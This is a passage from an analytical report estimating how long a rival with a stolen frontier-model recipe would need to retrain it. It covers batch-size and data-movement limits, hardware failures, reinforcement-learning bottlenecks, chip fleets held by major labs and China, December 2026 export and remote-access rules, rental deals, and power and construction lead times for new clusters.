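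The limit has probably come down since. *Trends in AI* now estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, and the newer estimate of algorithmic progress is about sixfold a year. With those two rates, L is five and a half months. The November dashboard still lists longer training as a source of compute growth, but gives no new figure for how fast run lengths are growing.

All these numbers are rough. New chips arrive in jumps, so a developer that waits a month often gains nothing. A developer can also add chips or change methods partway through a run, and it keeps its cluster when the run ends. These complications make the exact limit doubtful, but a developer that trained for two years would certainly end up with an outdated model.

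Nine months is the longest a training run can take and still make economic sense, but a run can finish much faster. A government in a hurry might pay for a cluster large enough to finish in three weeks. The nine-month limit matters more to a rival with few chips. If its calculated training time is two years, it would do better to get more hardware or a newer recipe before starting.

### Training steps run one after another

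A developer adjusts the weights in steps, and each step needs the weights that the previous one produced. Many chips can share the work of one step, but none of them can begin the next one early. The duration is therefore also

time = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × seconds per step

where the batch size is the number of tokens in each step. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the numbers for two small models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters took 50,863 steps of about 0.70 seconds on 80 chips, or 9.9 hours. A model with 3 billion took 254,313 steps of about 0.56 seconds on 160 chips, or 40 hours. The second run had twice the chips and slightly faster steps, but it took four times as long because it had five times as many steps.

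The same arithmetic applies at frontier scale. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a maximum batch size of 94.4 million tokens for the larger of its two models. Suppose a rival uses that batch size to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^26 FLOP. The run has about 353,000 steps of 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP each. On 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a step takes 7.2 seconds and the whole run takes 29 days.

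The rival can finish sooner by putting more text into each step, which reduces the number of steps, or by spreading each step over more chips, which makes each step faster. Past some point, neither method saves more time.

#### The critical batch size

Training software uses each batch to estimate which way to adjust the weights. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and doubling it cancels out much of the noise, so the model can learn nearly twice as much per step. A very large batch already gives an almost correct estimate, so doubling it mostly wastes compute. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two cases.

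McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the trade-off. Their equation can take this form:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

tokens = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

Here B is the batch size and B_crit its critical value. S_min is the smallest number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E_min is the smallest number of tokens. At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. The table compares other batch sizes with the critical one, assuming the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size so that each step takes the same time.

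| Batch size and number of chips | Time | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| half the critical size | 150% | 75% |
| critical size | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 75% | 150% |
| 4 times | 63% | 250% |
| 10 times | 55% | 550% |

A rival that starts at the critical batch size can cut training time by at most half by enlarging the batch, however many chips it adds. With ten times as many chips, the run takes 45 percent less time but uses five and a half times as much compute.

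McCandlish and colleagues confirmed the general pattern on eight tasks, including image recognition, video games and a small language model. They also proposed a statistic for predicting the critical size from the noise in the batches. But Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the statistic underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude for two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

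They measured the critical size directly instead. They continued training each model from copies saved at different points, using a range of batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during training, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss with 43 percent fewer steps.

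Compared with 17 million tokens, DeepSeek's batch is more than five times as large and K2-Horizon's is twice as large. One likely reason is that these models trained on far more text. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Doubling the text therefore increases both the critical batch size and the number of steps at that size by a factor of about 1.4. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how this growth fits with the levelling off they saw within a single run.

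The method of adjusting the weights also affects how large a batch can be. Arcee raised its batch size after 5 trillion tokens, partly because it thinks Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek also used for V4, tolerates larger batches than AdamW. The K2 team's decision to halve its planned batch size suggests otherwise.

A rival could try a larger batch than the recipe specifies, but would have to retune other settings and might get a worse model. The time saved would probably be modest.

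Adding chips offsets the extra training time from a larger model more easily than the extra time from more training text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the model. A larger model adds arithmetic to each step, which can be split across more chips, while more text adds steps, which must run one after another.

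### Moving data between chips

The rival can also keep the batch size the same and divide each step among more chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide the work. Each chip can take some of the text in the batch, part of each layer's weights, some of the layers, or some of the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. Large runs combine several of these methods.

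Every way of dividing the work requires chips to exchange data. Chips that work on different texts have to combine their results before updating the weights, and chips that hold different parts of a layer have to exchange partial sums. Chips that hold later layers have to wait for the output of earlier ones, so developers cut the batch into small pieces and send them through one after another, as on an assembly line. With *p* groups of layers and *m* pieces, a simple schedule keeps the chips busy for *m* ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. For eight groups, that is 53 percent with eight pieces and 82 percent with 32. Better schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time, but they still need many pieces.

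As the number of chips grows, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, and eventually it spends much of its time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for three-month runs. On H100s, utilization stayed close to that of a single chip up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for models without separate experts. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no number of chips could finish in three months, because the delays in sending signals and starting calculations would total more than that.

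Both limits are far above 10^26 FLOP, but a rival in a hurry would want to finish in much less than three months. In their simplified formula, the largest run that chips can do efficiently grows with the square of the time available. Scaling down from 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days gives a shortest efficient run of about six days for 10^26 FLOP and two weeks for 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The six-day run would need roughly 460,000 H100s.

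These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. The formula assumes batches of 4 million tokens, and DeepSeek's much larger batches would allow a shorter run. It also assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, while recent developers often train smaller models on more text, which takes more steps. Faster connections would also help. In the simulation, making the connections between all the H100s as fast as those inside a single server raised the efficient limit twentyfold. A rival willing to waste chips could also exceed the limit, since extra chips still add some speed after utilization starts to fall.

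Data movement would probably lower utilization somewhat for a rival with 100,000 H100s, but the run would take longer than a week because the rival has too few chips.

### Failures during the run

The simulation does not account for hardware failures. Meta's pretraining run for Llama 3.1 405B stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance and changes of settings. It attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs. Automatic systems handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

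When one chip fails, the others usually have to wait while the system replaces it and reloads a saved copy of the weights. Meta still used more than 90 percent of the time for training, so the average stop took up at most 17 minutes. A chip that merely slows down can be worse, because it holds up thousands of others and is harder to find.

A larger cluster loses as many days to these delays as a smaller one, and they make up a bigger share of its shorter run. If all 16,384 chips were in use for the 54 days, Meta had one stop for every 46,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would stop about 1,500 times, whether it used 20,000 H100s for five months or 100,000 for one. At 17 minutes a stop, the delays would add up to 18 days. The run on 20,000 chips would take 164 days instead of 146, and the run on 100,000 would take 47 days instead of 29. A rival needs more reliable hardware than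 Meta had, or software that recovers faster, to get the full benefit of a large cluster.

Less experienced teams can lose more time to crashes and other engineering problems. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. They trained it for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. At the reported speed, the run would have processed 6.9 trillion tokens, but it processed only 5.5 trillion. These problems therefore seem to have taken up about a fifth of the time, on a cluster a sixteenth the size of Meta's.

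Training can also go wrong when all the machines work. During DeepSeek's V4 runs, the training loss jumped repeatedly, and going back to an earlier copy of the weights helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the system for choosing experts seemed to make worse. It found two techniques that kept training stable, though it can't fully explain why they work. A rival with the recipe could use both from the first day and avoid the weeks it might otherwise spend looking for a fix.

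### Why reinforcement learning is harder to speed up

In pretraining, the text already exists and the chips can process millions of tokens at once. In RL, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens a second, a 100,000-token attempt at a programming task takes about 33 minutes. The model may also have to wait for programs and tests to run. Other chips can work on other attempts, but they can't make this one finish much sooner.

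In the simplest form of RL, the developer updates the weights only after every attempt in the batch has finished, so a few slow attempts can hold up the whole cluster. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest attempt at a coding task took more than four times as long as the median. In tests with 256 attempts on 16 GPUs, *BatchGen* (2026) found that the last eight or fewer accounted for 30 to 80 percent of the time spent generating them.

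Long attempts make the problem much worse. *Libra* (2026) measured what happened when attempts grew from about 1,000 tokens to 32,000:

| Length of attempts | Generating attempts | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 30 seconds | 135 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 2,850 seconds | 527 seconds |

If the two phases ran one after the other, a thousand updates would take about two days with the short attempts and 39 days with the long ones. Attempts can also get longer during training. In one experiment in *Libra*, their average length rose from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens.

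More chips help less here than in pretraining. *WAR* (2026) notes that adding machines can still leave many of them idle near the end of each round. According to *ROSE* (2026), extra GPUs often help little with tasks that have a single long answer, because the speed of the slowest answers depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Extra GPUs help more with tasks where the model keeps reading new text, such as a program's output, because chips can process that text in parallel.

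Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time. A developer can start new attempts while updating the model's weights, and accept that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a method of this kind roughly halved the total time. *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and poorly used GPUs wasted 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step, so eliminating all of that waste would make RL 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Most of these measurements come from teams presenting a remedy, who have some reason to choose workloads where the problem is severe, and their clusters were tiny by frontier standards. Still, the measurements agree that slow attempts are the main obstacle, and none of the remedies removes the time a model needs to work through a long task.

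A developer can also train copies of a model on different kinds of task at the same time and merge them afterwards, as the K2 team did with five domains. This shortens calendar time without shortening any single attempt. A rival could do the same if it knew how to merge the copies without losing what each had learned.

### Stages that cannot overlap

Each stage of training starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a rival can't run the stages at the same time, though it can prepare the data and software for later stages in advance. RL can't begin until a pretrained model exists to attempt the tasks. Pretraining also happens in order. DeepSeek trained V4 first on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then lengthened them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and a million.

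The stages after pretraining can take a large share of the total time even when they need few GPU-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller run on up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Pretraining took about 23 days, training on longer documents 20 hours, a further stage of training seven days, and post-training about ten. Pretraining used 93 percent of the GPU-hours but only 56 percent of the time. The later stages ran on fewer chips, so the developers could have finished somewhat sooner by using more.

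RL can lengthen a training schedule without adding much compute, as it did for Olmo 3. The original RL runs took about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. After releasing the model, Ettinger and colleagues produced an improved version by continuing the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This added more than a third to the 56 days they had already spent, but only about 8 percent to the GPU-hours. Arcee writes that its competitors' RL runs go on for months.

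In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP model with a third of its compute in RL, pretraining needs 54 million H100-hours and RL needs 94 million. On 100,000 H100s, pretraining takes 22 days and RL takes 39, or about two months in total. On 20,000, the run takes ten months, which is longer than Epoch AI's limit. RL on the larger cluster will take more than 39 days if it can't keep all 100,000 chips as busy as the chips in a smaller cluster, which may well be the case.

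With 100,000 H100s, a competent rival would probably need about two to four months from the first step of pretraining to a finished model. It might finish in five or six weeks if the recipe used little RL and the hardware rarely failed. Doubling the cluster would shorten pretraining considerably but could leave much of the RL stage as slow as before.

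## Which rivals already have enough accelerators

Five American AI developers already have several times as many chips as they would need to retrain a model as capable as the best public ones of 2026. The large cloud companies do too, and at least one Chinese company, Alibaba, does on paper. Most smaller developers and governments don't, though some could rent the chips.

### How many chips a three-month run needs

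The table shows how many H100s it would take to retrain the model in 90 days across the plausible range of training compute, assuming 35 percent utilization in pretraining and 10 percent in reinforcement learning (RL).

| Training compute | H100s, if nearly all is pretraining | H100s, if a third is RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 68,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 190,000 | 340,000 |

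A rival following an RL-heavy recipe, assumed to take 10^26 FLOP, needs about 70,000 H100s to finish in three months. With half as many, it would need six months.

Real fleets mix several kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The unit doesn't account for memory, connections or software, so it overstates what some chips can do in training.

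### The five largest developers

Epoch AI estimates how many chips, owned or rented, each of the five developers was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e | 90 percent range | Multiple of 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 23 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 17 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 14 |
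| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 9 |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the power capacity the company has disclosed. The Anthropic estimate starts from an OpenAI memo about the company, and the DeepMind estimate depends on a guess that the lab uses between a third and two-thirds of Google's chips. These uncertainties hardly matter here, because even the low end of the lowest range is eight times the requirement.

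Together the five had about 6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide, so the five probably used less than half. The rest probably ran recommendation systems, image and video models, open-weight models and smaller developers' workloads. Google and Meta owned some of the rest, as their frontier labs may use only about half of their parent companies' chips.

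According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed TPUs equal to 2 million H100s, enough for 28 fleets of the required 70,000. If the requirement stayed at that level, many more companies would meet it within a year or two. But a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next frontier model, would need about a million H100e for three months if a third of the compute went to RL.

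Few of the chips are idle. OpenAI used about half its compute, or 900,000 H100e, for research and development at the end of 2025, and the other half mostly served customers. Retraining a competitor's model would take about 8 percent of the research compute for three months. A company willing to displace some experiments could do this without turning away customers.

A developer with fewer customers can spare more compute. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. It had already rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, and it agreed to rent roughly the same amount to Google from October. If paid enough, it could evidently spare several times the required fleet.

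### Sites with enough chips in one place

A national or company total can overstate the capacity available for one training run, because a run needs fast connections between its chips and works best at a single site. Epoch AI's list of large data centres included 28 with at least 70,000 H100e by the end of May 2026, and 25 of them were in the United States. The other three were Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China (130,000), one at Nusajaya in Malaysia (280,000) and an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam (84,000).

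Google owned ten of the 28 sites, and Microsoft owned four. Amazon, Meta, SpaceXAI, Oracle, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Alibaba owned all but one of the rest. The list is probably missing some sites, especially in China, so these counts are minimums.

Only six sites, all in the United States, had the 340,000 H100e needed for the largest run in the first table. Their users were OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. If the stolen recipe required a run that large, hardly anyone outside the leading American companies could repeat it at one site in three months.

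On this evidence, no government outside the United States and China has such a fleet for its own use. The United Arab Emirates comes closest. Epoch AI projects that a site owned by the Emirati company G42 will reach 250,000 H100e in December 2026, but OpenAI is its listed user. South Korea's domestic AI programme planned to train A.X K2 on 512 B200s, equal to about 1,300 H100s.

Even some well-known developers have far too few accelerators. At $2 per GPU-hour, the yearly R&D compute spending that Denain and Wu studied would pay for about 8,000 H100s running all year at MiniMax and 12,000 at Z.ai. Using all of these chips, the RL-heavy run of 10^26 FLOP would take MiniMax about two years and Z.ai 16 months. Both companies have probably expanded since, but each would need more than five times as many chips to finish in three months.

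### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled, made and rented abroad. Other researchers have made separate estimates of smuggling and renting.

| Source of chips | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | ChinaTalk's range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | |
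| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 670,000–9 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving, and got almost the same figure. This agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible, but ChinaTalk would be surprised if it were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

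The higher estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and covers chips smuggled through 2025. The evidence includes trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Estimates of rented compute are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the range of 670,000 to 9 million, and the upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could be using. ChinaTalk's narrower range depends on guesses about particular clusters, mostly in Southeast Asia.

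Estimates of what Chinese companies own agree more closely. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimate for legal and domestic chips is higher, at 1.4 million, partly because it also includes chips from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

The total of 2.8 million H100e is 40 times the requirement, but much of it is poorly suited to a large training run. Nearly half the legally bought compute is H20s, which Nvidia made for China and which have about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. They are good for serving models but slow at training them. Smuggled chips may be hard to keep running in a large cluster because Nvidia won't service them. The remaining chips are spread across many companies, all of which also have customers to serve.

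Alibaba's Zhangbei site alone has enough accelerators, if they train as well as their H100e rating suggests. ByteDance probably has access to enough as well. The largest unknown in ChinaTalk's count of overseas compute is a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's main maker of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships the equivalent of 23 million. Half of Huawei's output is the Ascend 950PR, which is designed for processing users' prompts and probably has slower memory than other leading AI chips. Excluding the 950PR, the year's production is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or seven times the requirement.

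Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably do less useful work than Nvidia chips with the same rated performance. If Huawei's Ascend 910C reached half the utilization of Nvidia's H100, a rival would need about 180,000 910Cs to replace 70,000 H100s. That is more than 40 percent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Chinese government could direct that many to one company for a project it considered urgent, but an ordinary developer would struggle to buy them.

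Supply may also get tighter. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI assumes will run out in 2026. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia's chips for their best models. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. The article doesn't explain what the signs are, so this is weaker evidence than a developer's own account of its hardware would be.

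### What the export rules allow in December 2026

For part of 2026, Chinese companies could buy the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

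A full allowance would have been enough for the run. But Beijing refused most deliveries, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips, and on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped selling AI chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter. At SemiAnalysis's price of $31,000 for an installed H100, that is about 77,000 chips, roughly the number needed for the run if a single company had them all.

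Two days after Nvidia's announcement, the United States also restricted renting compute. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on chip shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent.

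The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at a total processing performance of 12 million, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, summed over all the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would take 12 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, even with almost no RL. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its chips among them.

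The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A Chinese developer already using a large overseas cluster would have just enough time to finish a three-month run begun when the rule took effect. After that, it would need a licence, its own chips or a way to hide its identity.

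Chinese companies seem able to use overseas chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of delays over long connections. The chips in a run need fast links to one another, but the engineers can be far away, and they only have to send the training text once. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens would take up about 130 terabytes at four bytes each.

### Renting a cluster

A non-Chinese rival can still rent accelerators, and recent deals are much larger than 70,000 H100e. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Google's deal with SpaceX covers 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes Google's GPUs are Blackwell chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which would make the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

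The price Google paid per GPU-hour is more than twice the $2 that earlier estimates of a run's cost assumed. At that price, renting the chips for the RL-heavy run would cost about $660 million instead of nearly $300 million. Google may have paid a premium to get so many chips at once, as Epoch AI suspects Anthropic did. GPU-hour prices in general also rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May.

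Smaller companies can rent on this scale too. Reflection AI, a startup that trains models, has a deal to rent compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At Google's price, that would rent about 46,000 H100e, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months if the recipe used little RL.

A longer contract is cheaper per hour but commits the rival to spending far more in total. In August 2025, a three-year lease cost about $1.30 per H100-hour. After the later 30 percent rise, leasing 70,000 H100s for three years would cost about $3.1 billion, ten times the price of a three-month rental at $2 per H100-hour. Cloud companies often want long commitments, and five-year contracts are typical for the largest customers, so a rival may have trouble leasing a large cluster for just one run.

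How far in advance a rival must book chips depends on whether the cluster already exists. Anthropic began using SpaceX's chips the same month the companies made their agreement. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave in 2025 for capacity due online in 2026. Early in 2026, it was still paying at most a third of the full rate. A rival in a hurry needs an owner willing to give up working chips, and because supply is tight, it would probably have to outbid an AI company that also wants them.

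### Whether anyone would notice

A rental this large is hard to hide completely. At $2 an hour, 70,000 H100s cost about $300 million a quarter, or 15 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers, though not always their names. The same rental would barely show in the accounts of Google or Amazon.

Cloud companies know who pays them, but they don't have to tell the public. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. The November rule gives providers a strong reason to find out whether they serve Chinese companies. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Technopolis News expects that overseas data centres will have to certify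 that they have no Chinese clients.

A Chinese developer could still try to rent through a front company whose real owner the provider didn't know. An American or European rival wouldn't need to hide, because the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what it trains. Its provider would see an ordinary training run and no sign that the recipe was stolen.

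## How long it takes to build a new training cluster

A rival that can't rent enough chips has to build its own cluster. In Memphis in 2024, xAI did this in about four months by filling an empty factory with chips and bringing in gas turbines on trailers. A company that waits its turn for a grid connection may need five years or more. Chips are the most expensive part of a cluster, but in 2026 its start date usually depends on when it can get enough electricity.

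### How much power the cluster needs

The first phase of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, is a good measure for current chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites xAI's figures of about 110,000 GB200 (Blackwell) processors and 210 megawatts. It takes the 210 megawatts to be server power and estimates IT power, which covers all the computing equipment, at 239 megawatts. To include cooling, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

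On these figures, 100,000 Blackwell chips need about 190 megawatts for their servers and 260 to 300 megawatts in total. An allowance of 150 to 200 megawatts would cover little more than the servers.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP that uses a third of its compute for reinforcement learning (RL) takes about three months on 70,000 H100s. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast, so the rival could finish the same run in the same time with about 28,000 of them.

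| Blackwell chips | H100 equivalents | Peak power with cooling | Cost of chips and site | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 51,000 | 52–61 MW | $1.7 billion | 4 months |
| 28,000 | 71,000 | 73–85 MW | $2.3 billion | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 253,000 | 261–304 MW | $8.3 billion | 24 days |

The costs are scaled down from Epoch AI's estimate of $9.1 billion for the first phase of Colossus 2. The 24-day figure is optimistic because extra chips speed up RL less than pretraining.

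If the recipe takes only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 20,000 Blackwell chips could finish training in about five weeks. They would need 20 months for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the top of the plausible range, which is too long to be worthwhile.

### Chips and network equipment

The International Energy Agency (IEA) listed grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on new data centres in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Packaging joins a processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* also mentions limited supplies of this memory.

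Nvidia is on course to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so the rival's order of 70,000 is about one day's output. The rival's difficulty is its place in the queue, behind customers who place much larger orders every year.

There is no reliable public figure for how long a new customer waits. Six months to a year is a reasonable assumption for a customer that pays well and faces no export controls.

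The cluster also needs thousands of network switches and a lot of optical cable. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of advanced chips and IT components have tightened, but gives no waiting times for network equipment.

### Grid connections, transformers and turbines

Connecting to the grid can take longer than any other step. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* gives waits of more than five years in Virginia and in the area of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. According to the IEA's November outlook, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives a worldwide total of more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so it greatly overstates the data centre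 capacity in the queue.

Even with permission to connect, a large site needs transformers to lower the voltage from long-distance lines. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks, about two and a half years, to arrive. The largest ones, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. Parts shortages contribute to the delays. Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing.

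Demand for switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that distribute and cut off power, is probably rising too. In *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, Penrod (2026) reports that 80% increase from one supplier, Hubbell.

A rival could generate its own power instead of using the grid, but new gas turbines are just as scarce. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) gives lead times of three years or more. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind that most large gas plants use.

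These waits are for large, permanent equipment. Smaller turbines derived from jet engines, and turbines mounted on trailers, have been easier to get, and the fastest builders have relied on them.

### The building and its cooling

A new data centre building takes roughly two years to construct, according to Global Data Center Hub. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, finds that construction times have fallen by about five months. Those projects average 65 megawatts, close to what the rival needs. But the finding covers only projects that have started construction, not those still waiting for permits or power.

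Once the roof is on, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the server racks and connecting the network. It assumes a later opening if there is no sign of cooling or power equipment by then.

Cooling equipment seems to arrive faster than power equipment. At Colossus 2, xAI installed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, within seven months of starting to clear the land. The rival's 28,000 chips would need fewer than 40 such chillers.

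An old data centre may be a poor choice for the new chips because its wiring and cooling may not cope with their power density. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold from 2020 to 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. An empty warehouse could be easier to convert.

### Which input sets the date

The rival can order everything on the first day and prepare the building while it waits. The opening date then depends on whichever input is last:

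opening date = the latest of (finished roof + 150 days, power, cooling, chips)

For a new building, the roof and fit-out take about two years, the transformers take two and a half, and a grid connection could take five. The building would therefore be finished at least several months before it had power, and cutting the wait for chips from a year to a month would not bring the cluster's completion date forward. With an existing building and mobile turbines, power could be ready in a few months, and the completion date would depend on the chips and the fit-out.

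Established developers shorten these waits by ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with power from them, according to Global Data Center Hub. A rival that starts planning only when it gets the recipe has no such orders, though a government that expects to steal a recipe could order the electrical transformers now.

### xAI's clusters in Memphis

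xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, construction began on 24 April 2024, and by 2 September, 131 days later, the site had 100,000 H100s, more than the 70,000 the rival needs. The 131 days exclude any time xAI spent beforehand finding the building and ordering chips.

| Date | Site and stage | H100 equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
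| 24 April 2024 | Colossus 1: conversion begins | 0 | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | Colossus 1 | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| 28 February 2025 | Colossus 2: land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
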